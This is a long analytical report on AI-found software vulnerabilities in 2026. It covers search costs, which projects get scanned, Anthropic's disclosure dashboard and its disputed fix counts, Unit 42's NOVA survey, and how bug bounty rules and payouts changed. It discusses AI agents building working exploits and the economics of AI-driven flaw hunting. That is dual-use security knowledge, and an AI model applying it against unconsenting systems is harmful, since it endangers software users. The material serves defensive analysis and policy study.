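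Reviewers kept 20.1% of the high-scoring leads from the fresh list, compared with 4% to 12% in the rounds that used the reach ranking. The team kept changing its search tools during the campaign, so the new list may not account for all of the improvement. Mature, heavily fuzzed code, including cryptography and the most relied-on libraries, yielded nothing.

The fresh list includes only actively maintained projects. This is sensible if somebody has to fix what the search finds, but it would leave out an abandoned library that thousands of systems still install. Log4j would also be missing because it is written in Java. The list excludes every project in the earlier reach ranking, so a typical project on it probably has fewer users than one in that ranking. De Wachter and colleagues name none of the affected projects while disclosure continues, so nobody outside the team can yet check how many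 people each flaw could harm.

### A weak model inside a useful system

Two kinds of tool selected the functions shown to the model. The first searches a project's history for fixes that added a safety check in one place but not in similar code elsewhere. It was the most reliable source of real findings, but it depends on earlier fixes, so it has less to search in a project that nobody has examined. The second searches the current code for risky patterns, such as copying data into a fixed-size buffer with a length taken from the input.

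The model, Intern-Decision-4B, is small enough to run on a gaming PC. It scores possible answers to set questions, such as whether a function handles data from an untrusted source, and writes no text. On its own it is a poor detector. Given a vulnerable function and an unrelated safe one, it scores the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time. When the safe function is a repaired version of the vulnerable one, this falls to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, one real fix changed a single term in a loop condition, and the model's score went from 0.307 to 0.294.

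With a cut-off of 0.5, the model caught 15% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 6% of sound ones. If one function in 200 is vulnerable, as the researchers assume in one test, the model would raise about 80 false alarms for every vulnerable function it caught.

De Wachter and colleagues used the scores only to decide what reviewers should read first, apart from a low minimum score in some searches. Ranking by score placed 16 of the 75 known flaws in the top 25 for their project, compared with about 11 in random order. On the team's own search results the advantage looked far larger, with 24 confirmed findings in the top ten compared with about three in random order. They call this larger advantage an upper bound, because reviewers read from the top and were less likely to confirm anything further down.

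Stronger AI agents and human reviewers then checked the leads. The team confirmed 187 findings and rated 12 as critical, 148 as high, 23 as medium and 4 as low, based on each flaw's worst plausible impact. Every finding caused a crash in a test program and again in a build with extra protections, but a crash in a test program doesn't prove that an attacker could reach the flaw in the real software. Some of the 187 may be less serious than rated, as happened with many CVE records claimed in fuzzing papers.

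The team's system also misses many known flaws. Its pattern tools flagged 18 of 41 that involved writing outside a buffer, but only 7 of 19 that involved reading outside one and 2 of 8 that involved using memory after the program had released it. On smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains, all 61 leads were false.

### One deep search or thousands of shallow ones

The reported costs differ enormously, partly because they pay for different things.

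| Search | What it covered | Reported cost | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's kernel run | One project, mostly 7% of its code | $1,213,430 | About $1,280 per flaw giving full control |
| DARPA's follow-up prizes | More than 30 projects | $830,000 | $10,000 per vulnerability |
| Gross's tool | One known flaw in one part of the kernel | About $3 a run | Not comparable, as the flaw was known |
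| De Wachter and colleagues | More than 4,000 projects | Three desktop computers, plus checking | Unknown |

OpenAI describes its figure as an upper bound, and the figure includes the cost of building a working attack for each flaw. Averaged over all 1,724 reproduced flaws, the cost is about $700 each. DARPA's $10,000 is what it paid the teams, who also had to write fixes and deal with maintainers, so it is a poor guide to their computing costs.

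De Wachter and colleagues used machines with list prices of about $4,000 to $7,000 each. Two of these machines searched the histories of 900 to 1,100 projects an hour, so a first pass over the whole list of projects ranked by reach would take about four or five hours. But the team did not record what the stronger agents and the reviewers cost, and they say they did not test their hypothesis that cheap searching lowers the total cost of finding a flaw.

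If the $1.2 million spent on the kernel had been split equally among the 4,245 projects on the reach-ranked list, each would have received $286. Somebody would also have to build each project, work out how to run it and find out who maintains it. If that cost $200 per project, $86 would be left for searching, and the search would match the kernel run's 948 flaws only if each one cost $385 or less to find, under a third of the price in the kernel. That is possible in software that nobody has searched, because the easy flaws are still there, and the higher share of leads that survived review on the fresh list also suggests it. But a flaw in the kernel affects far more machines than one in most libraries, so finding 948 flaws across small projects might prevent less harm.

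Judging by the test on known flaws, a shallow pass, in which a reviewer reads the top 25 functions in each project, will also see only about one flaw in five. A library that has been through such a search is safer than before but still worth examining. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says AI has been particularly useful for finding logic errors, which may not cause a crash, and the pattern tools in this search don't look for those.

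Low costs alone do not give anyone a reason to examine neglected projects. OpenNET notes that contests such as Pwn2Own pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one attack like those in the kernel run, 16 to 55 times the $1,280 that each cost OpenAI. At those prices, searching the kernel could be very profitable. Finding a flaw in a library with no bounty would earn nothing for the same cost, and OpenSSL's $2,000 in donations before Heartbleed would have paid to find only one.

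## Which projects have AI-found vulnerabilities come from?

Thomas and Erin Ptacek argue in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that unglamorous software was safe partly because the best experts ignored it. Those experts worked on browsers, which brought them money and status that routers and printers did not. Because AI agents make expert attention abundant, the Ptaceks expect people who look for flaws to stop picking targets and "just aim at everything". They worry mainly about attackers, but defenders can use the same agents.

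ISRG (2026), the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects that projects with "the means and motivation" could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, while most others become extremely vulnerable. It also expects the average gap between defenders to narrow, citing Firefox, which has always had less money for security than Chrome and is now catching up. The 95% guess depends on a program having a finite stock of flaws, which Spring denies.

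If the Ptaceks are right, AI-found vulnerabilities should come from all kinds of software, including programs that no expert bothered to examine, whereas if ISRG is right, they should come mostly from projects with money and staff. By late 2026 there was evidence for both views. AI auditors had searched thousands of small packages, but the flaws that outsiders can trace to a named project come mostly from established, well-known ones.

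### How Anthropic chose what to search

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own systems. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

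Anthropic also searches open-source software. By the same date it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Even if all of those were real, about 50 partner organisations therefore accounted for over 60% of the serious finds. Most of the early benefit went to organisations that could already afford security teams. Their code isn't necessarily worse, because a company like Microsoft has far more of it than a typical open-source project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix what they find in their own products without reporting it to Anthropic's public register, so outsiders can't check the partners' results.

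Anthropic describes its open-source targets in general terms, as projects that underpin much of the internet and of its own infrastructure. The company's researchers regularly test new models on about 1,000 code repositories from OSS-Fuzz, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). If the scan began from a similar list, it began with software that somebody had already set up for fuzzing. Most of the widely installed projects that De Wachter and colleagues ranked by reach would not have been on such a list.

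The researchers gave four reasons for concentrating on memory errors in C and C++ programs. Critical systems use these languages. Experts have already removed the easy bugs from such programs, so finding another is a good test of a model. Crashes are easy to verify, and the team knows this type of flaw well. Only the first reason concerns harm, and the second also leads academic teams to heavily searched code.

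Within a project, the model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents start with the highest-rated files. Another agent then checks whether each report is "real and interesting", partly to remove flaws that would affect one user in a million. So the number of users affected influences which flaws Anthropic reports, though it is unclear how much it influenced the choice of projects.

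Carlini and colleagues searched famous projects very thoroughly. They ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000, and found several dozen flaws. Several hundred runs on the video tool FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Searching 1,000 projects at those prices would cost $10 million to $20 million, so they may have searched many of the others less thoroughly.

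In October Anthropic added *OSS Scanner*, a free service that maintainers can join. It accepts established projects with a critical impact on infrastructure and considers exposure to remote attacks, usage, GitHub stars, how often the project is updated and OpenSSF's criticality score. The last two count against libraries that are rarely updated. A core maintainer also has to sign up, and Anthropic aims the service at projects that can already keep up with serious reports. These requirements are a reasonable way to avoid overwhelming volunteers with unchecked reports, but they leave out most neglected critical projects.

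### What the scan had found by November

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard shows how many findings reach each stage. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith's (2026) *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
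| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% applies only to the 6,376 reviewed candidates, about 17% of the total. The firms start with the most serious candidates, so the other 31,590 may include more mistakes. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if somebody already knew about it, or if the maintainer won't fix it because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, often because the maintainers asked for everything.

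The number of projects with reports from the programme more than doubled, and the average rose from 5.7 reports per project to 7.5. Both trends are encouraging for neglected software, but these figures don't show which projects the reports came from.

### The projects with published records

Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public CVE records, from 42 projects. A count by project gives this:

| Project | What it does | Records |
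|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | Encrypts connections, often on small devices | 13 |
| FreeRDP | Controls one computer from another | 12 |
| LibreOffice | Office programs | 12 |
| Wireshark | Inspects network traffic | 7 |
| ClamAV | Scans files for viruses | 3 |
| FreeBSD | Operating system | 3 |
| Nine others, including Linux, Joomla and Mastodon | Various | 2 each |
| 27 others, including OpenSSL, nginx and PostgreSQL | Various | 1 each |

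Four of the 42 projects have 46% of the records. Four flaws also have two records each, so there are 91 separate flaws.

Most of these programs are well known, and several have paid developers. But the list also includes some that rarely attract researchers, such as DHIS2, which health ministries in many countries use to collect health data; Open62541, which connects industrial machines; and libass, which draws subtitles on video. By a rough classification, 14 of the 42 projects are libraries that other programs build on, the kind of software where neglected critical projects are most common. These libraries have 29 records, including 13 for wolfSSL and one for libexpat, which ranked first for risk in the 2015 census. There are no records for xz-utils, libxml2 or Log4j.

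One team can move a project up the list. In VulnCheck's April table of CVE records that credit Anthropic's researchers, eight of the nine for wolfSSL came from Calif, a security firm that was running a "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs". All eight are among wolfSSL's 13 on the dashboard, and without them it would have five, fewer than Wireshark. Which projects appear most often also depends a good deal on who keeps the list. Firefox had 28 of the 40 records in VulnCheck's table and has none on the dashboard, although the dashboard includes Mozilla's encryption library, NSS.

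The list is also biased towards projects that respond. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each finding first appears as a hash, a fingerprint calculated from its details, so that Anthropic can later prove it knew of the flaw. The project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes.

Suppose Anthropic reports ten flaws to each of two projects on the same day. One project releases fixes after two weeks, and Anthropic can publish the details about 45 days later, roughly two months after the report. The other project never replies, so Anthropic waits the full 90 days to publish. Anthropic also lets maintainers decide whether to publish a security notice, so the second project may never get a CVE record for any of its flaws. A neglected project could have more flaws than wolfSSL and still be missing from the table.

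Anthropic has also missed some of its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past 90 days and still hidden (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The bias should shrink from January 2027, when Anthropic cuts the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others (*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*).

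The full register includes more projects than the list of CVE records does. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that 202 flaws had been fixed across 113 projects, fewer than two per project. The flaws are spread more widely than the table suggests, which fits the Ptaceks' forecast better than a list dominated by a few programs would. But the count includes only projects where somebody released a fix.

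### Why VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and has followed the programme since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since September, while Anthropic counts 629. The criticism got a lot of attention, partly because 217 looks very small next to 37,966.

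The counts mostly agree once they are laid out. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's register:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

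The first two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The main discrepancy is the 412 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched but hasn't marked as fixed in the register.

Anthropic marks a finding as fixed only when it publishes the details, normally 45 days after a patch, which probably explains part of the gap. This delay can't explain all of it, because the dashboard already counted 421 patched flaws in early September, and the register still marked only 217 as fixed on November 2, after the 45 days for those flaws had run out. Anthropic may have extended some of the waits or fallen behind with the register, which it updates in occasional batches.

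The better count of fixes is 629 patched flaws, about 12% of those reported to maintainers, up from 6% in May. The number of patched flaws rose by 208 between September and November, not by 15. VulnCheck's comparison with all 37,966 candidates is unfair to the maintainers, who had never heard of most of those candidates.

Anthropic's register defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, which VulnCheck also seems to misread. Garrity takes the rise in duplicates, from two in September to well over 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reports because many described the same bugs. The 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them are better evidence of collisions with other researchers.

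VulnCheck's argument about quality is stronger. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. The reports came from the service that skips human review, so they don't disprove the 94.2% figure, but they suggest it shouldn't be applied to unreviewed candidates. Curl is also one of the programs most heavily searched for vulnerabilities, and a larger share of a scanner's reports are probably wrong when there are few flaws left to find.

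The severity ratings look inflated too. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases, so the gap seems to come from what maintainers know about how people use their software. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't see. The count of 6,202 serious flaws that Claude reported in May could therefore fall by almost half if maintainers rated them all.

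### A wider survey by Unit 42

Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes a two-month search of 3,915 open-source projects. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a system called NOVA, which reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities. Only 85 of them matched public records. NOVA's agents read the code, build a working attack and replay it in a clean environment, and people do only the final review.

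| Language or ecosystem | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

The 82 projects in the last four rows are 2% of the total but account for 57% of the vulnerabilities. Unit 42 explains that many of these projects are large web platforms and business servers, while the JavaScript and Go rows cover thousands of mostly small packages. The survey therefore supports both forecasts, since agents examined almost everything, including packages of a few hundred lines, but found most of the vulnerabilities in a few dozen big programs.

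Small packages can still matter because other software builds on them. Unit 42 found 1,280 flaws in packages that other projects use, and 4,141 cases where an application could reach such a flaw through its own code. For 2,776 of those cases, NOVA built a working attack on the application. Counting these cases measures harm better than counting flaws, because it includes the effects on programs that people run. Unit 42 doesn't make clear whether its total of 14,090 includes the 4,141 cases. If it does, the number of separate flaws is closer to 10,000.

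Unit 42 doesn't name the projects or explain how it chose them, so outsiders can't check how many people depend on them. "Confirmed" means that NOVA's attack worked, but maintainers may still decide that some of the reported behaviour is intended. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, because the article promotes a product that blocks attacks on flaws before a patch exists, and customers have more reason to buy it if AI is finding thousands of unpatched flaws.

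NOVA's vulnerabilities differ greatly in type from those researchers credit to AI in the CVE catalogue. Only 4% of NOVA's were memory and calculation errors, and many of the rest were failures to check permissions or flaws that gave access to restricted files. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), a study by the security company Securin, compared 186 AI-discovered CVE records with all 40,323 published in 2026 up to that point. Memory corruption made up 50% of the AI-discovered records (58% elsewhere in the article) and 18% of all records. Injection flaws made up 4% of the AI-discovered records and 23% of all records.

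The kinds of flaw that AI finds depend heavily on the software people give it. Anthropic's researchers preferred to look for memory errors, so they searched C and C++ programs. NOVA searched mostly JavaScript and Go programs, which rarely have memory errors because the languages handle memory for the programmer. NOVA's results suggest that Verma's figures don't mean AI is good at finding memory errors and poor at finding injection flaws.

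### AI-found flaws in the CVE catalogue

The number of published CVE records more than doubled in 2026. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 109,300 between January 1 and December 5, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. November had 17,223, nearly six times as many as a year earlier.

Few of these records credit AI. VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026). That is about 3% of the 34,900 records published in those months, and less than a tenth of the increase over the first half of 2025. By November VulnCheck could attribute 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The true share is surely higher by some unknown amount, because the organisations that write the records fill in the credits differently and many researchers don't mention their tools.

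Growth by publisher gives a rough idea of where the extra flaws come from. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) compares 2026 up to about mid-May with the same period in 2025. Records rose 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. All four have staff or volunteers who handle security full time or close to it, as ISRG would predict. But records issued by GitHub, which covers a very large number of open-source projects, rose 476%. GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli said that no project accounted for more than about 7% of that volume and no reporter for more than about 3%. The rise also began before Mythos. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), there were four times as many reports on GitHub in the first three months of the year as in the previous 90 days, from more than twice as many people.

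The GitHub figures are the best public evidence that AI has widened the search for vulnerabilities, but they don't distinguish important projects from trivial ones. New reporters may also choose fashionable targets, as academics do. AI software is one example. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days in OpenClaw, a single AI package.

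The projects on Anthropic's list only partly match what attackers exploit. Content management systems, which people use to run websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* puts the number at 163. The content management systems Ghost, Joomla and TYPO3 account for four of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard. Attackers have exploited one of those four, a flaw in Ghost that lets anyone read its database. Carlini found it with a very simple script that prompted Claude to start from each file in turn, so searching more of these systems might be easy and useful.

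So far, AI-found flaws seem about as dangerous as others. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of the year, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Verma reports a rate four times the average, but that figure is based on just four exploited flaws.

### Neglected projects and unfinished famous ones

Neglected critical projects probably account for a minority of AI-found vulnerabilities. The clearest cases are the 187 that De Wachter and colleagues found in overlooked C and C++ software, and some of the 1,280 flaws that NOVA found in packages that other projects build on. Leaving out wolfSSL, 13 libraries account for 16 of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard, and one of those libraries is OpenSSL, which is hardly neglected any more.

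Most of the rest come from large or well-known programs that still have plenty of flaws. Unit 42's comparison of several AI models on 14 projects gives an idea of how many. The most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities and the least productive found 139, 93 of which no other model found. So the best model found at most 46 of the 139, or a third. If it found about the same share of all the flaws there, the 14 projects contain at least 700, and the best model missed about two thirds of them in one search. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by checking how many of a second catch were also in the first. The estimate would be too high if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, and too low if some flaws are easy for every model to find.

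*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues came from just 25 projects and led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox in the spring, and OpenAI's newer model has since found dozens more. This makes ISRG's 95% look optimistic even for a project with the means and motivation. In curl, by contrast, Mythos found only one real vulnerability in May, of low severity. ISRG says such projects are rare.

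Searching famous programs again is therefore still worthwhile, as OpenAI's kernel run suggested, so there is less reason to hope that searchers will soon move on to other software.

The evidence for ISRG's claim that AI narrows the gap between defenders is mixed. Firefox is searched much more thoroughly than before, but Chrome's published vulnerability records grew more than three times as fast as Mozilla's in early 2026, so Google may be pulling further ahead. The gap between small and large projects depends on whether anyone offers to search the small ones, as Anthropic and Unit 42 did without being asked.

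The Ptaceks' examples of neglected targets, such as routers and printers, are almost absent from the public results. Anthropic's scan and NOVA both covered open-source code, and Project Glasswing's partners search their own products in private. Most of the code in devices like routers and printers is secret, and manufacturers are best placed to search it. The same is true of many of the firewalls and business servers that attackers now favour.

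The neglected projects that Anthropic did reach are hard to identify. Of the 680 projects that have received its reports, 638 have no public CVE record on the dashboard. Some of these are well-run projects whose disclosure windows are still open, and others will be libraries where nobody has answered the report.

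## What has AI done to bug bounty payouts and rules?

Many bug bounty programmes now pay less for ordinary flaws and require more from newcomers before anyone reads their reports, while rewards for a few very difficult attacks have gone up. Open-source software has lost the most. By October 2026, its main shared bounty had closed to new reports, and Google had stopped taking reports of flaws in its own open-source code.

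### Why cheap reports cost so much to receive

The time it took to write a report used to give companies some protection from worthless submissions. A language model can now write a long, plausible report in minutes, but somebody at the company still has to check whether the flaw exists.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add up the costs at each stage. In simplified form, each real flaw costs

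(*g* + *v*) ÷ π + *r*

where *g* is the cost of producing a report, *v* is the cost of checking it, π is the share of reports that are real, and *r* is the cost of fixing a real flaw.

Suppose a researcher spends $4,000 worth of time on each report, the company spends $200 checking it, and half the reports are real. Excluding the fix, each real flaw costs $8,400, of which the company pays $400. If AI cuts the researcher's cost to $10 per report but only 5% are real, the total falls to $4,200, while the company's part rises tenfold to $4,000. A 5% share is plausible. Daniel Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports sent to curl in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

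Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks of March 2026. Most were false or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Only estimates are available for open source. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, whereas some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of work, so a hundred would take one person between five and 20 working weeks. So far the increase, including the worthless reports, has mostly hit the most popular projects.

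Many of the additional reports are valid but duplicate known flaws, and a duplicate can take as long to check as a new flaw. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes a rise in duplicates and cases where outsiders found a flaw shortly before Mozilla's own automated tools did. Mozilla now gives those tools a seven-day head start.

Other additional reports describe real, new vulnerabilities. HackerOne's customers paid about 10% more in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. Microsoft's payments also rose, but it paid 63% more researchers, so the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Some of that fall may have come from Microsoft widening its rules to accept new kinds of report.

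### Rules for people who send reports

Oyama and colleagues collected the rules that platforms and companies introduced between 2023 and 2026. The table adds Mozilla's change and GitHub's latest one.

| Programme or platform | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | No pay for researchers with too few valid reports or too small a share of them | July 2023 |
| Immunefi | One report a day from new researchers until one earns money | October 2025 |
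| Node.js, on HackerOne | No reports from newcomers without a record of valid ones | February 2026 |
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for sending masses of poor reports in the hope that some pay | March 2026 |
| Mozilla | No reward without a test case that reproduces the flaw | March 2026 |
| GitHub | A working demonstration of every flaw | May 2026 |
| Cantina | A deposit with each report, which the sender loses if the report is spam | By June 2026 |
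| GitHub | Up to four reports from newcomers until they have a good record | July 2026 |

Sherlock, Immunefi and Cantina specialise in blockchain software. Sherlock's rule is older than the flood of AI reports, so platforms already had trouble with poor reports before then. Oyama and colleagues also mention identity checks, which shut out researchers in some countries entirely.

Requiring a demonstration of the flaw moves the work of checking from the company to the sender. This filters out careless reports more than AI ones, because a good AI auditor already reproduces a flaw before reporting it. It can also block honest people. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found private keys exposed online, but reviewers closed its reports without payment because it hadn't proved that the keys worked, which would have required a real attack.

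Some requirements also favour software that people already search. In March 2026 Google began asking for proof of memory errors in its most important open-source projects. A researcher had to trigger the error through an existing OSS-Fuzz target or point to a fix that maintainers had already accepted, according to Rudra's *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (2026). This proof is easiest to provide for code already set up for fuzzing.

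A few programmes refuse all AI reports, including NodeBB's *Bug Bounty*, from a small open-source forum project that pays up to $256. NodeBB admits it can't easily tell whether someone used AI to write a report or only to translate it, so the ban may also exclude researchers who don't write English well.

### Can stricter rules make a company less safe?

Rules like these cost honest researchers time and money, and attackers never have to follow them. Oyama and colleagues explore the consequences by extending the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, in which expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. It works like this:

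1. The company posts a reward, and the platform's rules impose a cost on every researcher who takes part.
2. Experts keep joining until one more would gain no more than that cost.
3. Experts and attackers decide how hard to search. If an expert finds a flaw first, the company pays the reward. If an attacker does, the company suffers the damage.
4. The company also pays for triage, which costs β (beta) for each unit of effort the experts put in.

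When the cost of taking part rises by 36%, the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who remain have fewer rivals and search about 17% harder, but total expert effort falls by about 60% and attackers win about 41% more races. In the model's units, the company suffers about 3.6 more damage, pays about 2.4 less in rewards, and saves 5.6β on triage:

change in cost = 3.6 − 2.4 − 5.6β

The company therefore gains from the rules only if β is above about 0.21. Below that level the rules harm the company, but the harm is easy to overlook because each remaining expert wins 36% more often, which improves the platform's figures for the average researcher.

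Oyama and colleagues chose the rise in cost so that the number of experts would fall to 8.8, so that figure isn't a forecast. A company also can't look up which side of the threshold it is on, because β doesn't correspond to a number of dollars per report. The model offers only an argument that a threshold exists, and that argument depends on several assumptions.

The model's most important limitation is that it contains no junk reports. In the model, triage costs grow only with experts' effort, so the rules can save money only by driving experts away. Platforms introduced the rules to stop junk reports, so the model leaves out their intended benefit. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a filter that removes only junk would be better than any barrier that also deters experts. That seems right, but GitGuardian's case suggests that such a filter is hard to build.

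The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they don't, losing researchers does less harm. RAND, a research institute, estimated that the chance of two parties finding the same flaw is under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. CWE's rankings also showed that the types of flaw attackers use differ from those people publish.

Attackers in the model gain about three times as much from a flaw as a researcher does, so they win most races. If they win between 5% and 50%, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and more companies benefit from strict rules. Tripling the damage from a breach raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.21, so strict rules are most likely to hurt the companies that a breach would damage most.

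Finally, the model assumes that the company leaves its reward unchanged when it changes the rules. At the model's main settings, a company that also adjusts its reward never gains from stricter rules, because it could reduce the number of experts more cheaply by paying less. GitHub changed its rules and rewards together, so it is closer to a company that adjusts its reward.

### Less for ordinary flaws, more for hard ones

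In spring 2026 Google cut the basic reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, with more for errors that attackers could easily reach or exploit. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their previous amount, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google still expected its total payments for the year to rise. In its Android programme, it raised the top rewards and prioritised flaws that AI tools have trouble finding. It also stopped paying for most flaws in parts of the Linux kernel that it doesn't maintain, unless the researcher proves that an attack works on Android or on Google's devices.

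On July 27, GitHub split its bug bounty programme into a public programme and a permanent invitation-only group. GitHub (2026) lists the rewards for both. To qualify for the group, a researcher must have found one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. Invited researchers earn three to four times as much as those in the public programme for the same flaw. The earlier GitHub figures below come from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) and GitHub's *Rewards Structure*.

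| Flaw | Earlier reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting takeover of a Pixel phone's security chip, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The same, but not lasting | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Critical flaw at GitHub, invited researcher | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | $30,000 or more |
| Critical flaw at GitHub, anyone else | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | $10,000 |
| Medium flaw at GitHub, anyone else | $4,000 to $10,000 | $2,000 |
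| Flaw in Google's open-source code | Up to $7,500 | None, as Google takes no reports |

Mozilla made a similar change without announcing new amounts. It now reserves its highest reward for attacks that take over Firefox's main process, which has the most access to the user's computer. OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

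These companies seem to expect AI to find the easy flaws, so they keep the large rewards for work that still needs people. That division is already breaking down. In October, XBOW's researchers used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days, and Google paid them a record $250,000 (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*).

Google also reversed part of its spring cut that month and quadrupled the basic rates for memory errors in Chrome, which would raise the $500 reward to $2,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel cost about $1,280 for each flaw that gave full control. If flaws in Chrome cost about the same to find, an AI search would lose money at $500 per flaw and make money at $2,000, so a company can attract or deter outside AI auditors with fairly small changes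 to its rewards.

### The Internet Bug Bounty

HackerOne has run the Internet Bug Bounty since 2013 to pay researchers who find flaws in open-source software that many companies share. The researcher received 80% of each reward and the project 20%. Researchers first reported a flaw to the project's maintainers, and could claim a reward only after the maintainers had dealt with it and published a notice. The bounty therefore never paid for worthless reports, but maintainers still had to read the ones people sent in the hope of a reward.

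The programme was always small. Its payments total just over $1 million for thousands of flaws, according to HackerOne's *Supply Chain Bounty Table*. HackerOne's customers paid $89.1 million in the year to June 2026 alone, mostly for flaws in their own systems.

Its rewards also depended on how many companies took part. Each sponsor set the amount it would pay for a flaw of each severity, and HackerOne added these amounts together to get the public reward. A sponsor could change its amount or leave at any time. The reward for a critical flaw reportedly fell from $9,250 to $2,257. HackerOne's published policy doesn't list amounts, so it can't be used to check these figures. Sponsors leaving or reducing their amounts could explain the 76% drop, even if none of them thought critical flaws had become less important.

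On March 27, 2026 the programme stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, whereas most of the companies that tightened their rules complained of junk reports. Paying for more discoveries would have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

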